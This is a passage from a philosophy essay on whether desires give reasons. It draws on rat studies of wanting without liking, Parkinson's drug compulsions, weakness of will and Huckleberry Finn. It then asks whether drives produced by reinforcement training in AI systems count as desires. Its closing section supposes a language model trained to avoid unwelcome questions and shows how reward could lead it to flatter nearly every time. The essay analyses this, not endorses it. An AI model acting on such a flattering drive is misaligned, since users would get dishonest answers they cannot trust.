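Hájek and Pettit's own solution is to let the meaning of "good" depend on who uses it. Suppose "A is good" means "I approve of A". When the woman learns "A or G", what she approves of may change. The sentence "A is good" may then express a different statement from the one she started with, and its probability need not be 2/3. Lewis thought this was too easy, because it gives us no reason to regard the new statement as the claim that A is objectively good. Another familiar problem is that two people who disagree about what is good seem only to be reporting different attitudes.

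Another version of their proposal concerns what is right. Many philosophers hold that the right action is the one with the best expected results, given the agent's own probabilities. On this view, her evidence can change which action is right without changing what is good. A value-based theorist can accept this version more easily, because it keeps value independent of desire.

These ways around Lewis's argument matter less to Gregory than one might expect, although he sets the argument aside. He holds that wanting to smoke is believing that there is some reason to smoke, and that a weak desire is a belief in a weak reason. He does not say that the strength of the desire equals the person's confidence that smoking is good. If he needs a formula, one like Broome's would suit him better than the one Lewis refuted. Archer's objections therefore threaten his view more than Lewis's proof does.

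Lewis's proof does not apply to the appearance view, because that view does not equate how good something seems with the probability that it is good. The smoker may assign zero probability to the claim that a cigarette would be good and still find that it seems good, just as someone can be certain that two lines are equal while one looks longer. New evidence will change her probabilities by the Bayesian rule, but how good the cigarette seems need not change with them. Lewis's argument would threaten an appearance theorist only if he added that a *fully rational* person's desires always match her probabilities of goodness, which Stampe's argument does not require.

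## Evidence from people who want what they do not value

The smoker who sees nothing good in her cigarette is an invented case, and a philosopher who doubts that she is possible can always say that she must see some good in it. Research on animals and patients offers real cases. Neuroscientists can measure how strongly something attracts an animal separately from how much the animal enjoys it. Their results bear most directly on the motivational claim, that a desire can move an agent who has no value belief about its object.

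### Liking without wanting

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested this theory by injecting 28 rats with a toxin that destroys the nerve cells that release dopamine. Rats with this damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve beside food unless they are fed through a tube. Berridge and Robinson analysed only the 12 rats that never began to eat again during the experiment, because they wanted to know whether rats could still like food after they had stopped wanting it.

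To measure liking, they ran sugar water into each rat's mouth through a thin tube and filmed its face. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. Human babies make similar faces on the day they are born. The damaged rats made as many pleasure reactions as healthy rats did, and their reactions increased when the solution was sweeter. Three of them reacted normally even though they had lost over 99 per cent of the dopamine in both brain regions the researchers measured.

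These reactions might have been reflexes, since a rat still makes them when its forebrain is disconnected. Berridge and Robinson therefore gave eight of the damaged rats a new sweet taste and then made them ill. After three pairings, both damaged and healthy rats gaped at the taste they had liked before. A rat can learn this only if its forebrain is working, so the reactions probably reflected how much the rats liked the taste.

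A rat can also want something without liking it. In an earlier experiment by Berridge and Valenstein, an electric current in the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly but did not increase their signs of pleasure in the food and, if anything, increased their signs of disgust. Berridge and Robinson call what was missing in the first experiment incentive salience, the property that makes a reward or a sign of it attractive and hard to ignore. They write "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish this attraction from a considered desire for a goal.

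A pleasure-based theorist of desire must say that the damaged rats still want sugar, because they are still disposed to enjoy it, but an action-based theorist can say that they do not, because they will do nothing to get it. The action-based answer is more natural, since the rats starve even with food beside them.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that the separation is so deep and calls it "apparent". He argues that it would be efficient for evolution to specify each goal once, so that the same specification makes an animal work for a reward and feel something when the reward arrives. He takes "wanting" in these experiments to be an approach response that an animal learns by association. If he is right, the experiments show less about the pursuit of goals than the word "wanting" suggests.

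### A disgusting taste and an electric shock

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made rats want something they had only ever found disgusting. Whenever a certain metal lever slid into the cage, each of 12 rats received a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. The rats soon began turning away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in.

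The next day the lever appeared without any salt water. The rats went to it at once, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted salt since the injections. A lever that had never predicted anything attracted them no more than before. A few days later, when their salt levels were normal again, the salt lever attracted them much less.

If a rat has anything like a belief about the value of that lever, its experience should have taught it that the lever was bad. The attraction therefore did not come from what the rat had learned about value. The study separates wanting from past experience, but it does not separate wanting from liking, because more than 80 per cent of the rats also made pleasure faces at the lever, and they plainly enjoyed the salt water when they tasted it again.

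The salt was also good for them. Their attraction was a better guide to what they needed than their memories were, as we would expect from Shaw's account of basic desires. In some earlier experiments, rats that had learned an action that produced salt and then became deficient performed it more only after they had tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. An animal's response to a cue can therefore differ from how it acts on remembered value.

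In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) got rats to seek out something that gave them no benefit. They made certain cells light-sensitive in the rats' amygdala, a brain region that helps give things motivational importance. A laser activated these cells whenever a rat came within two centimetres of a metal rod that gave electric shocks. The rats kept touching the rod and took about 14 shocks a session, while rats without light-sensitive cells took fewer than two. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, the rats with light-sensitive cells climbed over it and shocked themselves about 10 to 12 times in 20 minutes.

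Pleasure in the laser does not seem to fully explain why the rats were drawn to the rod despite the shocks. Nguyen and Berridge tested this explanation by letting the rats switch on the laser without being shocked. About 40 per cent of them didn't, yet the rod had attracted those rats almost as strongly as it had the others. This comparison included only 11 such rats, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

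Whether these rats are a problem for the appearance view depends on what it means for something to seem good. A defender could say the rod seemed good to them while the laser was on. Ordinary rats kick bedding over a shock rod, as they would at a threat, and the attracted rats hardly did so, but this suggests only that the rod did not seem bad to them. Signs of pleasure would be better evidence that it seemed good, and the rats that ate under electrical stimulation show that an animal can go after something without such signs. If "seems good" means only "attracts", the experiments cannot count against the view, but the view is then empty, as it risked being in the smoker's case.

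### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and doctors treat it with drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it. Some patients who take these drugs begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Non-Motor Symptoms*, a review from 2025, gives rates of 14 per cent for such compulsions overall and 3 to 8 per cent for gambling. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, a study of patients in southern Brazil, lists earlier estimates of 10.1 per cent in South Korea, 13.6 per cent in the United States and Canada, 29.3 per cent in Italy and 58.3 per cent in Spain. Scanferla and Djamshidian (2026), in *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, say that up to 40 per cent of patients may be affected. Many patients are too embarrassed to mention these habits unless a doctor asks, so the lowest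 figures may be undercounts.

The drugs are probably not the only cause. Scanferla and Djamshidian find that the compulsions are strongly associated with drugs that imitate dopamine, but also with personality before the illness and with becoming ill young. According to the 2025 review, untreated patients can have the same compulsions. But a patient who knows that his urge to gamble comes from his tablets is in much the same position as Shaw's Tom, and has little reason to trust the urge as a sign of anything good.

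These figures count compulsions but do not record what the patients believe about gambling. A patient may find it thrilling and so believe something good about it, at least at first. *Parkinson's disease under dopamine replacement therapy as a human framework*, a 2026 review, lists craving and persistence despite harm among the features that these patients share with addicts. A patient might persist because his desire outweighs what he thinks good, or because he thinks the thrill is worth the money.

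Experiments with drug users come closer to showing people acting without believing that what they pursue is good. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes a study by Fischman in which cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel, or another for salt water. They said that both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. When asked, they often insisted that they had been trying both equally.

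These users evidently did not believe that the cocaine button was better. But unlike the smoker, who knows she is reaching for a cigarette, they did not know they were favouring it. It is doubtful that they intended to choose cocaine over salt water, and an unnoticed influence on a choice might not be a desire. An experiment that matched the smoker's case would need people who knew what they were choosing and still saw nothing good in it.

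### When the wanting goes and the judgement stays

People can also see clearly that something is good and not want it. Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that this can happen to people who are depressed or in despair.

In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) asked 52 patients with major depression and 51 healthy people to rate how much they liked and wanted various snacks, first from pictures and then with the food in front of them. From the pictures, the patients said they liked the snacks about as much as the healthy people did, but wanted them less. The difference in wanting was about five points on a 0-to-100 scale, and it disappeared once the food was within reach.

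The five-point difference is small, and the researchers' own Bayesian test gave weak evidence for it. The association with loss of interest and pleasure was stronger, since people with more of this symptom also gave lower wanting ratings from the pictures. The researchers did not ask the patients whether they believed there was reason to eat the snacks. Saying one likes biscuits is close to believing a biscuit would be nice, but a patient could believe that and still think eating one was pointless.

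This result is somewhat difficult for Gregory, who thinks that depressed people still have their desires but aren't moved by them, because the patients reported less desire and not just less effort. If the reason they saw to eat was the pleasure of eating, and they expected as much pleasure as anyone, they should have believed as strongly as anyone that they had reason to eat. He could reply that they were rating a felt pull, which his theory distinguishes from desire.

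### Desire as what drives learning

Some philosophers have used findings about dopamine to say what desire is. Fred Dretske held that an animal's desires determine which outcomes act as rewards in its learning. For example, a rat that gets sugar by pressing a lever presses it more often because it wants sugar. Timothy Schroeder (not the Mark Schroeder of the Humean theory) went further and *identified* desire with this role. On his view, a smoker wants to smoke because her brain uses the representation of smoking to drive learning, so that smoking strengthens whatever led up to it. She does not have to enjoy smoking or believe anything good about it.

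Carolyn Morillo argued from the same neuroscience that desires are episodes of pleasure. Her reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, were that the release of dopamine *is* pleasure and that this release also causes action when it combines with belief. Timothy Schroeder agrees that a single dopamine system lies behind the familiar signs of desire, but he thinks pleasure is one of that system's effects.

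The rats without dopamine are strong evidence against Morillo's view, because they seem to have had the pleasure without the dopamine. They fit Timothy Schroeder's theory better. A brain without dopamine cannot use sugar as a reward in the way he describes, so his theory correctly implies that these rats do not want sugar.

Other evidence fits Timothy Schroeder's theory less well. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is not needed for learning new likes and dislikes, since the damaged rats learned to dislike a sweet taste. The salt lever also became attractive to the injected rats before they could learn anything in their new state. Schroeder could answer that learning to dislike a taste is not the kind of learning he means, and that the injections changed what *would* drive learning before any learning took place. These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory depend less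 on dopamine's observed effects.

The theory also shares Morillo's assumption that the reward system is the key to understanding desire. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, list this idea among the dogmas that philosophers should examine. Even if it is right, it mainly supports the motivational claim, because a habit strengthened by learning may be no more rational than squinting.

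### People as reinforcement learners

Chandra Sripada applies a similar idea to human agency as a whole in *The Valuationist Model of Human Agent Architecture* (2025), where he defends the view that people are reinforcement learners. In a later talk, *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, he describes how such an agent works. A reward function gives each outcome a score. The agent learns to predict how much reward each action will bring in the long run, and chooses accordingly. These predictions are called values, but a value in this sense is only expected reward, which the agent need not think of as goodness.

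Suppose the reward function gives ten points for cheese and none for grapes. Sripada argues that an agent that predicts accurately and makes no slips can't choose grapes over cheese. More experience will not change this, because experience corrects the agent's predictions using the reward function as the standard.

Sripada accepts that people acquire new interests. Someone who starts life liking athletic displays and the company of his father and friends may, as a result, come to care about the Detroit Lions, an American football team, and find the team's wins rewarding. Sripada thinks that training the agent to reason about morality would not free it from its starting point either, because a moral principle can motivate it only if its reward function favours acting on that principle. He concludes that an agent with a bad reward function, whether human or artificial, is not truly responsible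 for what it does, though he leaves open whether people are agents of this kind.

If they are, the closest thing they have to a belief about value is a prediction, which can be true or false, but whatever sets their basic aims is neither true nor false. A Humean and Parfit could both accept this description, because it is about how people come to pursue things, not whether they have reason to pursue them.

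The experiments with salt and shocks are hard to explain with a simple version of the model. On that version, a rat that has tasted only disgusting salt should predict more of the same, and a rat should predict less reward after each shock. Sripada could say that the state of the brain alters the reward as well as the prediction. That would imply that the laser rewarded the rats when they were near the rod, even though many of them would not work for the laser alone.

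### What the experiments leave open

The motivational claim is now hard to deny. Unless a rat believes that shocks are good, something other than a belief about value makes it cross the barrier. Gregory can call this a compulsion rather than a desire, as he does with some addiction, but the rats behaved as animals usually do when they want something. They overcame obstacles to reach the rod and sought out sounds they had learned to associate with it.

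No experiment can show by itself that such a desire justifies the action it causes, because that conclusion also requires a premise about reasons, which experiments cannot supply. Nguyen and Berridge counted crossings and shocks, and philosophers who accept these counts can still disagree about whether the rats had any reason to climb. Mark Schroeder's definition implies that the rats had a reason if they wanted to touch the rod, whereas a value-based theory implies that they had none unless touching it was worthwhile in some way.

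A measure of attraction is also not enough to establish the rationalising claim, because that claim is about whether an action makes sense from the agent's own point of view. Familiar human actions are more useful evidence here.

### Weakness of will

A weak-willed person intentionally acts against her own judgement about what would be best. For example, a woman might order another drink although she thinks she ought to go home. Her action shows that a desire can be stronger than the reason she sees for it. It does not show that she can want something she sees no value in, because she probably believes that the drink will be nice.

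Donald Davidson argued in *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) that even someone who has a drink when she thinks it better to go home acts on a judgement of value. She judges that going home is better *given everything she has considered*, but makes the mistake of not concluding that it is simply better. Instead, she judges that having the drink is simply better, and acts on that judgement.

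Terry Robinson and Berridge offer an explanation of addiction that does not need this extra judgement. On their theory, repeated drug use can leave the dopamine system over-sensitive, so that a cue such as the sight of a drug sets off a brief surge of wanting, even in someone who sincerely wants to stop. Her judgement need not change, though it might change briefly and then change back. To rule this out, a researcher would have to ask her during the surge what she thought best, and the question might well interrupt the surge.

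Most philosophers think weak-willed action is irrational, because the agent fails by her own standard. But the action still makes sense in light of her desire. The woman's desire for a drink explains why she called the waiter, though it would not have made sense of her pouring the drink on the floor. If a desire can rationalise an action in this limited way when the agent thinks the desire is outweighed, the next question is whether it can do so when she sees no reason for the action at all.

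### Actions from emotion

Rosalind Hursthouse says in *Arational Actions* (1991) that people do some things intentionally, but not for any further purpose or because they think them good. In one of her examples, a woman in a wave of hatred tears at a photograph of her enemy and gouges out the eyes. In another, a widower rolls in his dead wife's clothes. People also kick a car that will not start, or jump up and down with excitement. Hursthouse says that people do these things because they are in the grip of an emotion, and would not do them otherwise.

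Hursthouse was objecting to the standard explanation of action by a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. It would be silly to say that the woman believes damaging the photograph will hurt her enemy. Michael Smith replied that the standard explanation doesn't need that belief. The woman wants to scratch out the eyes in the photograph, and she believes that she can do it by moving her fingernails in a certain way. His reply saves the standard explanation, but it also concedes that she can act on a desire and a belief that are not about value.

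Gregory could say that the widower, like Jeff with his project, believes his action is fitting. An appearance theorist could say that being among the clothes seems good to him. Both suggestions are plausible for the widower, whose action brings him close to someone he loved. They are less plausible for the man who kicks his car, who might call the action stupid even while doing it.

We understand the man who kicks his car mostly because we know what anger is like, but understanding an action is not the same as finding it rational. Hursthouse calls such actions "arational", meaning that they are neither rational nor irrational. If she is right, a desire can make an action intelligible to other people without making it sensible for the agent.

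### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a boy from the slaveholding South who travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes that by helping Jim he is stealing from Jim's owner, who never did Huck any harm. He decides to turn Jim in. But when two men looking for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, Huck tells them that Jim is white. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

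Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), read this as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that this reading gives Huck too little credit, because his sympathy is more than a feeling that happens to have a good result. During the journey he has talked with Jim, heard his hopes and fears, and come to see him as a person much like himself. Huck therefore lies because of the very thing that makes it right to help Jim, although he could not say so. On her view, he acts for a good reason and deserves praise for it, even though his stated morality condemns what he does.

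Arpaly makes the same point about rationality with Emily, a student who has always thought that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless and unhappy in the programme and leaves, and she thinks she is irrational for giving in to her feelings. But if her feelings are a response to many signs that the programme does not suit her, which she has never consciously put together, then leaving is more rational than staying, even though she believes otherwise.

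These cases support the rationalising claim only if Huck and Emily have no value belief in favour of what they do. Gregory can say that Huck has contradictory beliefs, including an unspoken one that he has a reason to protect Jim. But Huck is shocked when Jim talks of getting his children out of slavery, by stealing them if necessary, which suggests that he does not believe enslaved people in general deserve freedom. So if he has an unspoken belief, it is probably about Jim in particular, and such a belief is hard to distinguish from caring about Jim.

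The appearance view fits this part of the story well. Betraying Jim strikes Huck as something he can't do, although he believes he should. Here, however, the appearance is right, and Huck takes his better response for a weakness because he trusts the mistaken morality he was taught. This suggests that an appearance can deserve some weight even when the agent has been told, wrongly, that it is unreliable.

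On Arpaly's own reading, Huck responds directly to Jim's fear and friendship without thinking of either as a reason, just as Shaw's strawberry eater responds to the ripeness of the fruit. This reading requires neither a hidden belief nor an appearance of goodness. All three readings predict that Huck would tell the same lie to the same two men, so we can't use the scene on the river to choose between them.

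None of them implies that Huck's desire itself justifies the lie. A boy brought up by abolitionists might believe that he ought to help a runaway, but want to hand him over and do so. His desire may be as strong as Huck's and conflict as much with his stated morality, yet nobody would say that he acted for a good reason. Huck's desire deserves respect because, in wanting to help, he is responding to Jim's claim to his help, which Jim would have even if Huck had never wanted to help him.

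## Whether a drive produced by training is a desire and gives a reason

Huck's desire to protect Jim responds to something that gives him a reason to help. An AI system's drives come from training, which can strengthen a tendency even when there is no reason to act on it. Before asking whether such a drive gives the system a reason, we need to know whether it is a desire, which depends on what training produces inside the system.

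### How reinforcement makes a drive

Computer scientists use the word "policy" for the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose a policy has to choose between two actions. It has a score for each, and the higher one action's score is relative to the other's, the more probable that action becomes. Both scores start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. The policy picks the first action, and the training program assigns a reward of 1. In one standard method, the program then changes each action's score by

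learning rate × reward × (chosen − probability),

where "chosen" is 1 for the action the policy picked and 0 for the other. The learning rate sets the size of the changes, and here it is 0.4.

| Action | Change in score | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| First (picked) | 0.4 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.2 | about 0.60 |
| Second | 0.4 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2 | about 0.40 |

The policy computes the new probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 1.22 and 0.82, and dividing each result by their sum. If it picks the first action again and gets the same reward, that action's probability rises to about 0.67. After enough of these updates, the policy will pick the first action almost every time, and it then has a trained drive.

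The policy does not need to represent the reward for any of this to happen. The reward is a number in the training program's calculation, and it affects the policy only by changing the two scores. The scores don't represent value either, since adding 100 to both would leave the probabilities unchanged. The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes a similar point about larger networks in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*. The reward comes after the network has processed its input, so it can't affect that processing. Developers of some systems include past rewards in later inputs, where they can affect processing, but most policies never receive rewards in this form.

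### Critics and planners

Many systems also have a critic, a part that estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. The training program strengthens an action only if the result is better than the critic's estimate. If the critic's estimate had been 0.8 in the example above, a reward of 1 would have exceeded it by only 0.2, and the first action's probability would have risen to 0.52 instead of 0.60.

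A critic also allows a late reward to strengthen an early action. Suppose that in a video game a key earns no points but opens a door worth 10. After each step, the program calculates an error:

reward + 0.9 × (estimate for the new situation) − (estimate for the old situation).

The 0.9 makes later rewards count for slightly less. All the critic's estimates start at 0, and each update adds half the error to the old estimate. When the system first opens the door, which ends the game, the error is 10, so the estimate for holding the key rises to 5. Picking up the key has never earned a point by itself, but the next time the system does it, it moves into a situation with an estimate of 5. The error is therefore 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, which makes the system more likely to pick up the key again.

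Something similar happens in animals. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) describes an experiment in which monkeys got apple juice if they pressed the left-hand lever when a light blinked. At first their dopamine cells responded to the juice. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the cells responded to the light instead.

A planner, by contrast, uses a model to predict which situation each action will lead to, and compares the predicted results before acting. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of R-Max, a program that learns one table of what follows each action and another of how much reward each situation brings. R-Max then works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and begins the best one.

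A planner and a bare policy respond differently when the world changes. If a planner learns that opening the door now loses it 10 points, it will leave the key where it is. A bare policy will keep picking up the key until enough bad results have made that action unlikely. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* follows psychologists in calling the planner's choices goal-directed and the policy's habitual.

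### Which of these designs have desires

The theories of desire introduced with the smoker give different verdicts on the three designs.

| Theory of desire | Bare policy | Policy with a critic | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-based | No, since it has no beliefs about results | No, for the same reason | Yes, if its predictions are beliefs |
| Pleasure-based | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel | Only if it can feel |
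| Appearance view | No | Possibly, if the estimates guide its choices | Possibly, if it evaluates predicted situations |
| Desire-as-belief | No | No, if the estimates are only about reward | Only if it represents reasons as well as results |
| Attention-based | No | No | Partly, if it examines promising options more closely |
| Learning-based | No | Yes, while it is learning | Only if its evaluations also drive learning |

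On a cruder action-based theory, any disposition to bring something about is a desire, so even the bare policy would have one. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that theory also implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter. The better version requires beliefs about what one's actions will achieve. A critic doesn't supply these, because it rates situations without predicting which action will lead to them.

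None of the designs shows that a system can feel pleasure. "Reward" is just the name of a number, and a programmer could change its sign throughout the calculation and call it a "cost".

On Gregory's theory, to want the key is to believe that one has a reason to pick it up. Like a belief, the critic's estimate can be accurate or inaccurate, but it is an estimate of future points. A planner comes closer because it represents the fact that the key opens the door, but it need not represent this fact *as a reason*. For Scanlon, a desire draws attention to apparent reasons. A planner that spends most of its search on promising moves has something like this selective attention, but it may attend only to the results of its moves, not to apparent reasons.

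The learning-based theory excludes the bare policy because the representation of reward, if there is one, belongs to the training program. Whether it also excludes the critic depends on the version of the theory. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold that to desire a thing is for one's brain to treat it as a reward when one gets it. Pober objects with the example of Marge, who is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, tries some out of politeness and loves them. Their theory seems to imply that she wanted frog legs all along, though they could say that she wanted a certain taste and didn't know frog legs had it. Pober also objects that a desire has to move someone before she gets what she wants, and the reward comes too late to do this. He therefore identifies desires with *expected* reward.

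In an AI system, a separate program usually calculates the reward, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's version the desires would seem to belong to that program, if they belonged to anything. On Pober's version they would belong to the critic. Either way, the system might lose its desires when developers stop training it, because nothing in it would cause learning any more. Yet a planner that still works out how to reach the door seems to have desires after training stops.

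### Whether a critic's estimate is a seeming

On Stampe's view, the system wants the key if having the key seems good to it. A critic's high estimate for holding the key could count as this kind of seeming, since it does not rest on an argument and often comes before any evidence about the particular case. But an estimate that has no effect on the system's choices is only a forecast. Developers often remove the critic after training and leave the policy to act alone. In such a system, the critic's estimate is more like a coach's assessment of an athlete than like the way things seem to the athlete.

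Butlin writes about feeling rather than desire, but his conditions for pleasant and unpleasant experiences are useful here. Leaving consciousness aside, he suggests that such a state must pick out something present or imagined and motivate an action that amounts to evaluating it, such as approaching or avoiding it. More tentatively, he suggests that the state should be an input to further thought instead of directly causing an action. He considers AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go and has a network that evaluates possible future positions. During play, when no training is taking place, these evaluations make AlphaGo more likely to choose moves that lead to highly rated positions. Butlin contrasts this with a program for Atari games that assigns a value to each action and chooses the action with the highest value. He thinks those values are more like feelings of motivation, because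 they come at the end of the evaluation.

AlphaGo's evaluations can also persist against better information, as recalcitrant desires do. The network may rate a position highly although a deeper search finds that it loses. The search then changes the move, but the network will give the same position the same rating next time, much as the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal after someone has measured them. This is the best case for saying that something in a machine functions as a seeming, but one could equally call the rating a hasty belief about who will win. The rating is also about winning, and a likely win is good only if winning is good. An appearance theorist who wants to treat the rating as a seeming of *goodness* has to say that, for a system built only to win, seeming likely to win amounts to seeming good.

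### Whether trained systems are agents

A desire belongs to an agent, so the verdicts also depend on whether these systems are agents. Computer scientists have called them agents for decades, and Butlin argues that many of them are. He starts from Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour that a system has learned to produce in response to some feature of its surroundings, through an internal state that indicates that feature. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good meets this definition. AlexNet, a network that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, also meets it, but it is hard to see what goal AlexNet could be pursuing.

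In Butlin's view, AlexNet is not sensitive to what its outputs make possible. During its training, the program showed it a picture, compared its answer with the correct one and adjusted the network. Its answer did not affect which picture came next. The system that learns to pick up the key, by contrast, does so because this lets it open the door. Butlin holds that a system is an agent, in a minimal sense, if it has learned to produce its outputs through a process that responds to their usefulness over a series of steps.

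The two-action policy probably fails this test. Its choices never change the situation it faces next, and Butlin says programs for such problems are generally not agents. Reinforcement can therefore produce a drive without producing an agent. He also accepts that a system remains an agent after its developers stop training it, because its behaviour still has the right kind of history. If someone trained a second network to copy that behaviour from recorded examples, the copy would not be an agent, even if it always did the same thing.

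Planners have a stronger claim to be acting for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that systems which search ahead with a model of their environment can reasonably count as doing so. As Dung reports the argument, such a system represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on them. One such fact is that the key opens the door. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is stricter about agency itself. It holds that any kind of agent must be able to model what would result from its actions, which would exclude the bare policy however it had learned.

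Dung replies that searching ahead is only goal-directed control, and that acting for reasons requires more. He thinks the system needs beliefs that it can combine, use for different purposes and revise in light of evidence. It may also need to consider its reasons *as* reasons and endorse or reject them. He holds that these abilities are together sufficient, but leaves open whether there are other ways to act for reasons. Requiring reflection seems too strong if small children act for reasons, as Shaw thinks Uma does when she chooses ice cream. But Butlin's account may require too little, because it implies that a route-finding program that had learned its own map would act for reasons.

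For Dung, this is one of several respects in which a system can be more or less of an agent. The others are how far it pursues goals, how independently it operates, how directly it affects the world and how far ahead it plans. A system can score highly on one and poorly on another, so it may be pointless to ask whether it is more of an agent than a cat. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, propose a similar scheme with seven capacities, and call a sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner agents with very limited abilities. Nicholas Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, would add how well a system keeps its representations coherent, because a system with more complex ways of choosing is more likely to undo with one action what it tried to achieve with another.

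### What the trained system wants

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a story to describe how a planner might get its desires. An agent called Dedra starts with no desires, and a demon can see her reward and edit her desires. Whenever she gets more or less reward than one would expect from her desires, the demon adjusts them to reduce the mismatch. The demon understands neither the world nor what her desires mean, so he uses crude rules, such as making whatever she was thinking about at the time more desirable.

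Dedra and the demon together form a system that learns to get more reward, but Dedra herself may want something else. If she was thinking about the key when the reward came, she may come to want keys. She could also come to want the reward itself, if she knew about it and had it in mind, though Byrnes expects this desire usually to compete with others. Since the demon's edits follow no overall design, her desires may also conflict, so that the same plan appeals to her or repels her depending on how she thinks about it.

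In this sense, a drive can clearly be independent of the reward that produced it, but that doesn't establish that it is independent of beliefs about value. Byrnes applies "desire" to everything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both, from wanting to get out of debt to being unable to resist a cigarette. He treats it as nearly true by definition that people choose the plan they find more desirable. On this usage, the smoker desires her cigarette, but Quinn's man would also desire to turn on radios if he considered leaving them off.

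Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, warns against assuming any of this about a system just because reinforcement produced it. He recommends calling the trained network a policy, a term that describes what the network does but not how it does it. He compares calling it an agent from the start to a detective calling one of the suspects the criminal. Researchers used the word "agent" before they trained large neural networks, so their using it is not evidence that reinforcement makes such networks plan. Turner suspects that reinforcement does tend to organise a network's abilities into the pursuit of goals, but he thinks this needs to be tested by experiment. He reserves "agentic" for a network that turns out to plan towards a goal it represents.

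Turner and Butlin disagree less than they seem to. Butlin's minimal agents must have learned from the results of their actions, and an investigator can establish that history without examining the network's internals. Turner asks what happens inside the network. They would disagree about the copy that learned from recorded examples, because it lacks the history Butlin requires, but Turner could find that it plans exactly as the original does. Turner's approach seems better for deciding whether the copy has a desire. If the copy predicts that the key will open the door and picks up the key for that purpose, its having learned to do so by imitation is a poor reason to deny that it wants the door open. Philosophers who explain a desire's authority by its function, as Shaw does, have more reason to care about the desire's history.

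### Language models after reinforcement

Butlin concludes that pretraining alone does not make a language model an agent, because during pretraining its prediction of each word does not affect its later input. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it never learned to select words based on what they would make possible later in the text.

Reinforcement changes this, but how much depends on whether we treat the whole answer or each word as an action. If the whole answer is one action, the model resembles the two-action policy, because its answer to one user doesn't affect the next question in training. If each word is an action, an early word changes the input for every later word, and the reward at the end reinforces the early words for what they led to. Butlin allows that a system can qualify as an agent by learning only from the total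 reward after each action, without representing where the action leads. Treating each word as an action therefore supports calling the model a minimal agent. There is much less doubt when developers train a model on long tasks, in which it might run a program, read the result and decide what to do next.

It is harder to say whether such a model is a planner. Butlin imagines a chatbot that predicts how a user would respond to each thing it might say. It would act instrumentally only if it also evaluated the resulting conversations and used those evaluations to choose its words. Language models can predict conversations, but developers do not usually build a separate planner into them. Turner's warning therefore applies to them in full, and Byrnes's account of Dedra applies only if they have learned to plan on their own.

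Dung gave language models low scores in some respects because ChatGPT, as he described it, acted only when prompted and produced only text. Models that use tools score higher, but Chai and Railton find that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, and that the agents' freedom is mainly in choosing plans and subgoals. A drive such as avoiding unwelcome questions is not an assigned goal, but it can affect how a model pursues its goals.

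A language model's evaluations may also not come from reinforcement. Butlin discusses evidence that language models have internal states that distinguish good from bad and affect which tasks they choose. He says these states appear to result more from modelling characters than from reinforcement. If so, a model's drive might resemble a role it has learned to play more than a habit strengthened by rewards. It is a further question whether such evidence allows anyone to ascribe beliefs and desires to a particular model.

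### Whether the drive gives a normative reason

Suppose that a model's drive to avoid unwelcome questions is a desire. The model can choose between a question about a poem's metre and a question about whether the poem is any good, and the honest answer to the second is no.

On Mark Schroeder's definition, the fact that the first question can be answered without disappointing anyone is a reason for the model to choose it, just as the coffee in the lounge is a reason for Susan to go there. The reason may be as weak as the reason to eat a car. A proportionalist, who thinks stronger desires give weightier reasons, faces a further difficulty because the strength of a trained drive can be an accident of training. Suppose flattering answers receive a reward of 1 six times in ten and honest answers four times in ten. If the model is equally likely to give either at first and the learning rate is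 0.4, the first update on average adds 0.02 to the score for flattery and subtracts 0.02 from the score for honesty. After enough small updates, the model will very probably flatter nearly every time, although the raters were almost evenly divided. Developers can limit this by penalising a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, but then the drive's strength depends on the size of the penalty, and it is odd to suppose that a lower penalty would give the model a weightier reason to flatter.

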